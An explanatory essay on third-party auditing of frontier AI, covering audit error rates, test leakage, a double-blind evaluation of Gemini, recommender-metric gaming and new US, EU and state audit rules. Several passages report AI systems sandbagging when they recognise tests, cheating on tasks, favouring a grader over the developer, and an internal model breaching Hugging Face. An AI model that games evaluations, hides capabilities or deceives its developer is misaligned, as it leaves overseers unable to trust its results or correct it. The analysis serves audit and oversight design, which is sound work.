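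An AAL-1 auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where inspectors assume the other side may cheat.

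AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits mainly catch mistakes and carelessness. Their false pass rate may therefore be low when a developer has overlooked a problem but close to 1 when it is skilfully hiding one, like the carmaker whose software recognised an emissions test. Even an AAL-1 audit could be useful to a developer that does not know how safe its model is.

### Sources of error

The table assigns the main sources of error to the symbols in the running example.

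| Source of error | Main effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tests, or unrepresentative ones | Higher β | More varied tests, at a higher F |
| Flawed scoring | Higher α or β, depending on the flaw | Human checks, at a higher F |
| A developer that trained on the test | Higher β | Secret questions |
| A model that recognises the test | Higher β | Realistic tests and access to the model's inner workings |
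| Missing access | Higher β, or higher α if the auditor assumes the worst | Deeper access, at a higher F |
| Changes after the audit | A true label becomes false | Monitoring and repeat audits, each adding to F |

#### Too few tests and flawed scoring

Suppose an unsafe model gives a dangerous answer to one harmful request in 1,000, at random, and the audit fails any model that does so even once. With 300 requests, the unsafe model passes 74 per cent of the time. No fee produces honest labels if β, the chance that an unsafe model passes, is above one third. The auditor needs about 1,100 requests to bring β down to that level and about 2,300 to bring it down to 0.1. The requests must also resemble real use. If the danger appears only in long conversations, short questions will not reveal it.

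A longer test also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If the grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model fails the 2,300-request test about 21 per cent of the time. If the grader also misses half of all dangerous answers, the auditor needs twice as many requests to keep β the same, which raises α to 37 per cent. Having people recheck every flagged answer would lower α but raise F.

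Many organisations now use AI models as graders. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports guidance from Google that these graders can miss unsafe answers, favour long answers and change their verdict when the options are reordered. They may also give higher scores to related models, which would help a developer whose own model did the grading.

Automatic scoring can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers use to compare models. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. Those flaws affect about 82 problems, so a model that solved the whole set correctly could lose up to 16 percentage points. The rate does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI audited the ones that looked suspicious.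 The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores.

Cheating also makes models difficult to score. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheated tasks counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that cheats has not shown whether it could have done the task honestly.

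If a safety rule required extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 40 hours, whether this model needed them could depend solely on how cheating was scored. Counting cheating as failure could let the model pass when it should fail, and counting it as success could make it fail when it should pass.

#### Tests the developer has seen

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* cautions that the study's abstract mentions "substantial instances" but does not give that fraction. Another study cited in *Double Blind Evals* found that leaks inflate scores, and do so more in larger models.

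In the running example, suppose a quarter of low sellers have accidentally trained on the test and are sure to pass, while the rest have a 10% chance. If none of them knows which group it is in, each expects a 32.5% chance of passing. A fee can still keep them all away, but only if it is between 19.5 and 20. A seller that deliberately trained on the test knows it will pass, so it would pay far more.

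A developer can also run many tests and publish the best result. Trask and colleagues describe a developer that tried 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the top scorer. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta, which did this before releasing Llama 4. If a low-quality product passes a test one time in ten and the results are independent, it has a 94 per cent chance of passing at least once in 27 attempts.

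#### Models that recognise a test

Some models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly and so stays below a safety threshold. Adding more tests of the same kind helps little, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the next. The auditor can make tests more realistic or look for signs of sandbagging inside the model, which requires at least AAL-2 access.

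Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that audits need to examine more than the finished model. According to MINT Research, Apollo expects signs of scheming to appear partway through training and then disappear from view before release. Apollo wants outside assessors to see intermediate versions of the model, training data and records of how the developer responded to warning signs.

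Apollo has tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version followed the grader's preferences over the developer's 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier version. This supports testing models at several stages of training, but it does not show that this kind of tendency disappears during training, since here it grew.

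#### Missing access and later changes

A thorough audit can still leave out the evidence that matters most for the next model if that evidence is outside the agreed scope. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. MINT Research notes that the review kept to this scope, although OpenAI's own analysis found increasing rates of complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the model responsible.

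*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without adequate justification. This would make it harder for a bad developer to pass by withholding evidence. Some good developers would also fail because their reasons for refusing, such as protecting trade secrets, did not satisfy the auditor.

Even a correct audit can go out of date within days if the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. The paper proposes that each certificate specify the model version, safeguards and type of use it covers, and expire when any of these changes materially. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine major events such as new releases as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically. Experts have not yet agreed on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

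### Improving the score without reducing the harm

A firm that knows how an auditor calculates a score may be able to improve it without making its product any safer. For example, a platform might keep showing a harmful video but change its caption to one that an automatic detector rates as safer. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study this problem in recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that users see, and prove under what conditions a score still limits the actual harm.

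Their model has these parts:

- A variant is one version of an item. The auditor publishes a list that groups variants with the same meaning into classes. In the ideal case, every variant in a class is equally harmful.
- The platform chooses what share of its recommendations goes to each variant. H is the total share that goes to harmful variants.
- A detector gives each variant a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means it looks more harmful. M is the average score of the platform's recommendations, and the platform passes if M is no higher than a published limit.

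A score is "manipulation invariant" if swapping variants within a class cannot change it. It is "certifying" if it gives an upper bound on H whatever the platform does. Averaging the detector's scores directly is not manipulation invariant if two variants in the same class have different scores, because the platform can show the one that scores lower.

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to give every variant the highest score that any variant in its class receives. They call this the semantic envelope. Let s be the lowest of these class scores among the harmful classes. Then, for every possible choice by the platform,

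H ≤ M/s.

Each harmful recommendation now has a score of at least s, so a harmful share of H contributes at least sH to the average score. If s is 0.85 and the average score is 0.20, at most 23.5 per cent of recommendations can be harmful.

The worked example has three harmful items and four harmless ones. Each harmful item has a plain variant that scores between 0.85 and 0.95 and a disguised variant that scores between 0.10 and 0.15. The harmless items score between 0.05 and 0.14, and the harmful ones are more profitable to show. The table gives the harmful share when the platform maximizes profit.

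| Highest average score allowed | Harmful share with direct scoring | Harmful share with the envelope | Ceiling that the envelope guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% | 11.8% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% | 17.6% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% | 23.5% |

With direct scoring, a platform that shows only harmful content passes at all three limits. In the running example's terms, β is 1 for such a platform, even though the detector works well on undisguised content.

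The envelope is the least strict repair that treats all variants in a class alike and never lowers a detector score. An honest platform may still fail unfairly if the auditor puts a harmless variant in the same class as a harmful one, because the harmless variant then gets the higher score too.

#### How labelling errors weaken the guarantee

Now suppose the auditor sometimes misjudges which variants are harmful. Let E be the share of recommendations that go to variants whose real harmfulness differs from the auditor's label for their class. The guarantee becomes

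H ≤ M/s + E.

This correction can be large because the platform can influence E. If the auditor has labelled even one harmful variant as harmless, the platform can give it every recommendation. E is then 1, and the guaranteed upper limit on H is 100 per cent or more. High average accuracy therefore gives no protection, because the platform can concentrate its recommendations on the auditor's few mistakes.

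Burnat and Davidson conclude that the auditor must either check every variant or establish a maximum error rate that applies to each one. If every label has at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the ceiling on expected harm at a limit of 0.20 rises from 23.5 to 28.5 per cent. This assumes the platform does not know which labels are wrong. If it finds out, it can again concentrate on the mislabelled variants.

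The guarantee also fails if the detector misses an entire harmful class. If the highest score in such a class is 0.05, a limit of 0.20 produces a ceiling of 400 per cent. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such a class as uncertified instead of hiding it in an overall figure.

The numerical tests use invented catalogues, and the theorems cover only the variants on the auditor's list. An AI developer could use a similar trick by training its model to refuse the exact wording of dangerous test requests but not paraphrases of them. An auditor could respond by scoring each kind of request by the model's worst answer to any wording. But nobody can list every way to ask an AI model for something, and a published list would give the developer more material to train on. An AI auditor would have to compromise between publishing the classes of requests, which this scoring method requires, and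 the secrecy needed to protect against leaked tests.

### A test of a Google model with hidden questions

An outside tester normally has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them, because developers almost never let testers have a copy of the model's weights. In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Brundage, tried a way to keep the questions private without obtaining the weights, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software for the test, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*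 that Google could not see the model's responses either.

The test ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its operator cannot read it. The design works as follows:

1. The enclave issues a signed fingerprint of its software, and each side checks that the software is what they agreed to.
2. The developer uploads its weights and code in encrypted form, and the evaluator uploads its questions and code.
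3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages, provided that an automatic check confirms they use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed should have them.

AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry body MLCommons. The questions, which no model had processed before, covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in the local context.

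MINT Research, summarising AVERI's report, says that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score for Gemini, so buyers learned that such a test is possible but not how the model performed.

The test also fell short of its design. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI could not inspect everything because removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also cannot rebuild every part of the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services sign and verify that fingerprint, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

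Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in a family already more than a year old, though the organisers describe it as "frontier class". It fitted on a single processor, but the largest models would need many encrypted processors working together. The pilot was still a large advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, which used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset.

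Hidden questions make it harder for a developer to train on a test, and the evaluator can reuse them, which should reduce the cost of later audits. A model can still recognise that it is being tested, and the results provide no information about the company's other models or its safety practices.

### Cost and staffing

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives rough estimates, "with very high uncertainty", of what audits might cost in a market that hardly exists. An AAL-1 audit might cost between $300,000 and $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year. The paper does not separately estimate the developer's staff time or the cost of a delayed release, both of which belong in F.

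Frequent model updates could make even the cheapest audit expensive. A developer that updated its model every month and needed a new AAL-1 audit each time would pay between $3.6 million and $7.2 million a year, about as much as the estimate for continuous oversight. Apollo thinks its proposed assessments would avoid delays because they would run alongside training.

At these prices, the audit fee alone would deter few dishonest developers. Suppose a false safety label were worth $100 million to a developer. Under the fee condition from the running example, a $1 million audit would deter the developer only if the false pass rate were 1 per cent or less. Deterrence would have to come mostly from a more accurate audit or a large fine.

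Trask and colleagues estimate that the double-blind test adds less than 5 per cent to computing costs. They say the main burden is legal agreements and code review, but give no hours or prices for either. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models.

Few organisations audit frontier AI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff. The article does not give the period the budget covers. Even at that size, AVERI does not plan to audit the whole industry. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as closer to a think tank that also runs pilot audits, so other organisations would have to do most of the audits.

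*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests combining specialist AI testers with accounting firms, law firms and security companies. Many of the people who understand frontier AI best own shares in the companies that need auditing. The paper would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, but would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work under supervision.

Rules in other industries treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least ten to meet the 10 per cent limit, or seven to meet the 15 per cent limit. There may not be that many frontier developers, so the paper suggests that AI auditors may need a higher limit or other kinds of clients.

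## Audit and challenge rules for frontier AI

Lawmakers have begun to require audits of frontier AI developers, but nobody has yet measured how often these audits are wrong. Illinois will require large developers to buy an audit every year. California has set rules for auditors without requiring anyone to hire them, and a bill in Congress would add licensed verifiers for the largest companies. Six companies have made a voluntary promise to the White House. The European Commission, state attorneys general and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have powers that amount to government challenges.

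### Who needs an audit, and against what standard

The developer chooses and pays its auditor under the Illinois law, the California rules and the federal bill. The Illinois law, California's SB 813 and the federal bill's rules for compliance audits forbid payments that depend on the result. But auditors, like rating agencies, still have an incentive to please the company that pays them so that it hires them again the next year.

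| Arrangement | Who must have an audit | Standard | What becomes public | What a pass gives the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The Act's duties, mainly to publish a safety framework and follow it | Summary and redacted report | No stated protection |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, from 2028 and 2029 | Nobody | State law, or the verifier's own methods | Details of the auditors | Evidence in a lawsuit |
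| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (proposed) | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | The developer's own framework, subject to federal minimums | Summary and redacted report | No stated protection |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (proposed) | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The verifier reports to the Commerce Department | No stated protection |
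| White House accord, September 2026 | Six signatories, by promise | None set by law | Nothing required by law | No legal protection |

#### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's audit requirement as unique among the states. California's and New York's earlier frontier AI laws require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

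From January 2028, each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from its internal use of models. The audit would therefore cover an internal research model like the one that breached Hugging Face, if that model met the Act's computing threshold.

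The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, but may forbid note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

#### California

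California has focused on the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations and procedures for suspending them. Each designated organisation must report yearly on its methods and funding, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about any developer.

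The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must pay a fee and describe its methods and qualifications, but it does not have to show how often its audits are right. It may not review its own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the past year, was materially responsible for the audited matter at the client. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. In the final version, the ban on seeking or accepting such a job applies to individuals only while they are working on the audit.

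#### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One of the two kinds of check it would create is a yearly compliance audit, which large developers would buy. The audit would be much like the one in Illinois, except that a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the developers' frameworks.

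The largest developers would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The verifier would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

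#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A signatory that ignored it would face embarrassment but no fine for breaking the accord itself.

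### Powers held and powers used

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, with or without independent experts, when the provider's documents are not enough to tell whether the provider has complied or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 101 allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches of a provider's duties, for misleading answers to the Commission and for refusing access. It does not list false advertising, so to fine a provider for a false advertisement, the Commission would have to connect it to one of those violations.

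Illinois addresses false labels more directly by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the law's main penalty clause names only large ones, so a smaller developer could break the ban without facing that penalty. New York also expressly bars private suits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's frontier law does not expressly bar them, and it lets employees sue over retaliation.

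The FTC has an older and broader power under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The agency expects companies to have evidence for objective claims before they make them. This helps with credence goods, because the FTC can win a case by showing that the seller lacked good evidence, even if it cannot prove the claim false. In 2025, for example, it obtained an order against Workado, whose AI-text detector was advertised as 98 per cent accurate but was 53 per cent accurate in testing. The FTC could also pursue a company that signed the White House accord and falsely told customers it was complying.

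| Authority | What it can act against | Largest fine | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Breach of a model provider's duties, misleading answers, refusal of access | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Power two months old |
| Illinois attorney general | False risk statements, missing audits, breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Act takes effect in January 2027 |
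| FTC | Deceptive or unfair practices | Usually none for a first deceptive claim | Investigation of AI developers under way |
| Federal and state attorneys general under the FRONTIER Act | Knowingly false safety reports, missing audits, breach of the framework | $1 million per violation per day | Bill pending |

An FTC official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September 2026. Axios reported that it covers OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and had been under way for weeks. An investigation does not mean the FTC has found that anyone made a false claim.

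None of these authorities has to challenge a fixed share of claims. They decide case by case, and in the running example, deciding that way left one label in ten false even with a large fine. Developers also can't estimate the challenge rate under a new power, because it has no track record.

Frontier AI is easier to audit than organic food in one respect, because it has few sellers. An authority overseeing thousands of farms must sample them, but one overseeing ten developers could examine them all every year. It would then not need a reputation for carrying out random checks, though it would still need an incentive to check carefully.

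### How a low seller could pass

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework. According to the law firm Akerman, the law does not empower the state to say which models are good or bad, and leaves the public to judge what developers disclose. A developer with a weak framework can earn a pass by following it. That pass may be accurate as a label for compliance with the framework, but if buyers take it to mean that the model is safe, the false pass rate for such a developer is close to 1, however competent the auditor.

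The penalty clause may even discourage ambitious promises, because developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. A developer that promises 100 safety tests and runs 60 risks a fine that it would have avoided by promising and running only ten. Publishing the frameworks helps only if readers can tell a demanding one from a lax one, and the experiment with AI accuracy scores suggests that many buyers struggle with even simpler evidence.

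The federal bill partly closes this gap with its minimum requirements and licensed verifiers. But under its standard, verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, not whether that risk is low. The earlier low-quality product was worth 94 to its buyer, cost 20 to supply and did expected harm of 60 to other people. If that harm were catastrophic, the product could still pass, because its benefit after subtracting the cost of supply is 74, which exceeds the harm. It could pass even if a safer alternative were better for society. Verifiers would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and developers would have good reason to give them generous forecasts of the benefits.

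Licensing also gives verifiers a reason, in principle, to be cautious, because a verifier can lose its licence for missing a deficiency and is protected if it lists many and something goes wrong. That should reduce false passes and increase false failures. The developer's freedom to choose its verifier creates the opposite incentive.

Neither state requires anyone to repeat a random sample of the auditor's work, as engineers did in Gujarat. California's registry agency may investigate an auditor after receiving a complaint, but a developer that has received a lenient pass is unlikely to complain. The federal bill leaves much of the oversight of verifiers to later regulations, which could include random re-checks.

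Publication does help when lenient auditors share a label with strict ones. An Illinois report must name the people who did the audit and carry the lead auditor's signature. If the developer doesn't redact those details, informed customers can give less weight to a lenient auditor's work. California's designation could also become a recognisable mark of better auditors if the criteria are strict.

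### What protection a pass gives

None of the American statutes described here gives a developer full immunity for passing an audit. California came closest with an earlier version of SB 813, which, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Newsom signed a version without that presumption, although Weil wrote that the bill had failed. An audit done to a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

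This wording refers only to whether an audit took place, not to its result. A court could reasonably treat a bad report as evidence against the developer, which would make audits riskier for low-quality sellers. If courts gave credit merely for hiring an auditor, low-quality sellers would want one too.

Connecticut gives more help to developers that pass verification. According to Weil, a pilot programme there lets the state approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court without shielding them completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

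Illinois has no clause making a clean audit a defence, but it excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would probably cite its clean audit to show both. If that made false claims harder to prove, the state would have to challenge more of them, as in the running example.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must also consider commitments made under an approved code of practice when it sets a fine. If signing the code reduced the fine, the Commission would have to expose a larger share of breaches to deter them as strongly.

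The rules also differ in what a developer must have known to be penalized. The U.S. House of Representatives bill punishes a false safety report only if the developer knew it was false. The Illinois exception covers only statements that were reasonable as well as honest. The EU can fine a developer for negligence. Ignoring a warning is therefore riskier under the Illinois and EU rules than under the House bill.

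### Whether the penalty outweighs the gain

Illinois caps a first penalty at $1 million, only 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Even if the state exposed every false statement, a single penalty of that size would deter only lies worth less than $1 million. To match the value of the $100 million safety label imagined earlier, the attorney general would have to prove 34 separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each.

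Making the audit compulsory removes another deterrent. In a voluntary scheme, a low seller can save the audit fee by giving up the label. In Illinois, a large developer pays the fee whatever it claims, so the fee no longer discourages false claims. A penalty for failing can replace it. Suppose that a false claim is worth G to a developer that passes and that no later challenge follows. A developer that fails loses the benefit of the claim and pays P. It gains nothing on average by lying if

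(1 − β)P ≥ βG.

In the running example, with β = 0.1 and G = 60, a penalty of about 6.7 for failing deters false claims as well as an audit fee of 6. But if a false claim is worth $100 million and the penalty is $1 million, the false pass rate β must be below 1 per cent for the penalty to deter it. Even the reformed Gujarat audits had a false pass rate of about 14 per cent, which would require a penalty of about $16 million. The calculation also assumes that the attorney general sues after every failed audit, which the Act does not require.

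The federal bill's daily penalties could be much larger. If a court counted each day that a false report stayed online as a new violation, the developer could owe up to $365 million after one year. A false claim worth $100 million would then be unprofitable on average if the chance of being caught exceeded about 27 per cent. If the court counted only the day of publication, the maximum would again be $1 million.

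#### An illustration with the European cap

Suppose a developer's worldwide turnover last year was €20 billion, so the maximum EU fine is €600 million. A false safety claim in legally required documents would bring it €150 million in extra profit. Half of such claims are challenged, and a challenge exposes a false one 60 per cent of the time. These figures are all hypothetical, and the example assumes that the Commission can fine the developer for the false claim.

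| Case | Chance of exposure (q × d) | Fine if exposed | Expected fine | Gain from the false claim | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 30% | €600 million | €180 million | €150 million | No |
| Half the maximum fine | 30% | €300 million | €90 million | €150 million | Yes |
| Detection rate falls to 40% | 20% | €600 million | €120 million | €150 million | Yes |
| More valuable claim | 30% | €600 million | €180 million | €400 million | Yes |
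| Very valuable claim, always exposed | 100% | €600 million | €600 million | €700 million | Yes |

To deter false claims worth €150 million to a developer, the Commission must expose at least a quarter of them if it imposes the maximum fine. If it challenged every developer, each challenge would need only a 25 per cent chance of detecting a false claim. If the fine were half the maximum, the Commission would have to expose half of such claims.

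When the percentage cap applies, company size does not affect the chance of exposure needed to deter a false claim worth a given share of turnover. The maximum fine, 3 per cent of turnover, deters a claim worth 1 per cent only if the chance of exposure is at least one in three. It cannot deter a claim worth more than 3 per cent, even if exposure is certain. The law also uses the previous year's turnover, so if a developer's revenue has since tripled, the cap is only 1 per cent of current turnover, although the false claim may be worth more to a company growing that fast.

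Besides imposing fines, the Commission can ask a provider under Article 93 to restrict a model's sale or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that refuses. If a quarter of this developer's sales came from the EU, withdrawing its models there for three months would cost it €1.25 billion in revenue, more than twice the maximum fine. The threat of withdrawal is credible only if the Commission is willing to deprive European customers of a model they rely on.

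The FTC has the weakest financial penalty for a first offence. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can order the company to stop making the claim and can seek civil penalties if the company breaks the order. In the model, P is therefore close to zero for a first offence, apart from lost reputation and legal costs.

### Objections and replies

#### The burden on smaller companies

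Industry critics have complained of an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which discusses a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The usual reply is that the duties apply only to large companies. At the rough prices given earlier, the most basic frontier audit would cost the smallest company covered in Illinois at most 0.12 per cent of its yearly revenue.

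The federal threshold could cover companies with much lower revenue. A developer with just over $50 million in revenue across three years might spend 3.6 per cent of its annual revenue on a $600,000 audit. But it would have spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time, and the audit would add less than 0.2 per cent to that spending. Preparing for the audit would also take staff time.

Thresholds based on revenue can miss dangerous models. Illinois does not require an audit of a company with revenue of $400 million, even if its model is as dangerous as a larger competitor's. Lowering the threshold would cover such companies but would also burden more companies that pose little risk.

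Overlapping state and federal rules are a separate burden. Illinois will let developers comply through an equivalent federal law if a state agency designates one. The federal bill would go further by overriding state rules on audits and safety reports. Its co-sponsor's summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it targets. If Congress passed the bill soon enough, the Illinois audit duty might never take effect. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argues that California has to lead because the federal government is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

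#### Box-ticking

A company can do well in an audit of compliance with its own framework just by keeping its paperwork in order. The Illinois Act partly addresses this by requiring a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. This could catch a company that writes a good policy and ignores it, but it would be less useful against a company that follows an inadequate policy. The federal bill handles that case better because it requires a separate assessment of adequacy, although the standard for that assessment is weak.

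Incident reports can provide a check that does not depend on the paperwork, but only for events that the law defines as incidents. Illinois counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The federal bill drops that condition, so it would more easily cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which involved computers and not physical injury. Illinois might still require a report of such a breach if the model had deceived its developer and seriously increased catastrophic risk.

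#### Confidentiality

Developers worry that auditors and officials will leak trade secrets or help attackers, and the laws allow redactions for both reasons. These redactions make the checks less informative. In Illinois, the developer sends the state only a redacted copy of the audit report, and the state's right to see the report is also subject to redactions. An attorney general who cannot read the most sensitive findings will miss some false claims.

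The federal bill is unclear about whether the Commerce Department would see the full audit report. One clause gives the department a redacted report, while another requires developers to send it an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Giving the department the full report and the public a redacted one would protect secrets while making problems easier to detect than if both received redacted copies.

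Secrecy can also hide what the government is doing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026) urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems under his executive order of 2 June. That framework is separate from the later accord. Without knowing what a review examines, buyers cannot judge its value and developers cannot tell how likely it is to expose a false claim.

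Employees can reveal some of what the redactions hide, as an employee did in the juice fraud described earlier. Illinois protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

#### Thin public expertise

A state can hardly challenge a false audit if it cannot judge audits. Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency will administer the Illinois Act, but its usual work is quite different from testing AI models. Even running an auditor registry is expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the scheme. At the prices quoted above, that money would buy at least eight basic audits a year, but the registry itself will not examine any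 models.

Funding is easier to secure than expertise. Illinois will charge large developers for administering its Act, and the federal bill would charge fees for its register of developers. To get expertise, the federal bill would allow panels of specialists to advise on verifiers' licences, the European Commission can appoint outside experts, and California must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors have the technical knowledge and some reason to expose each other's weak claims, but they share an interest in standards that all of them can pass.
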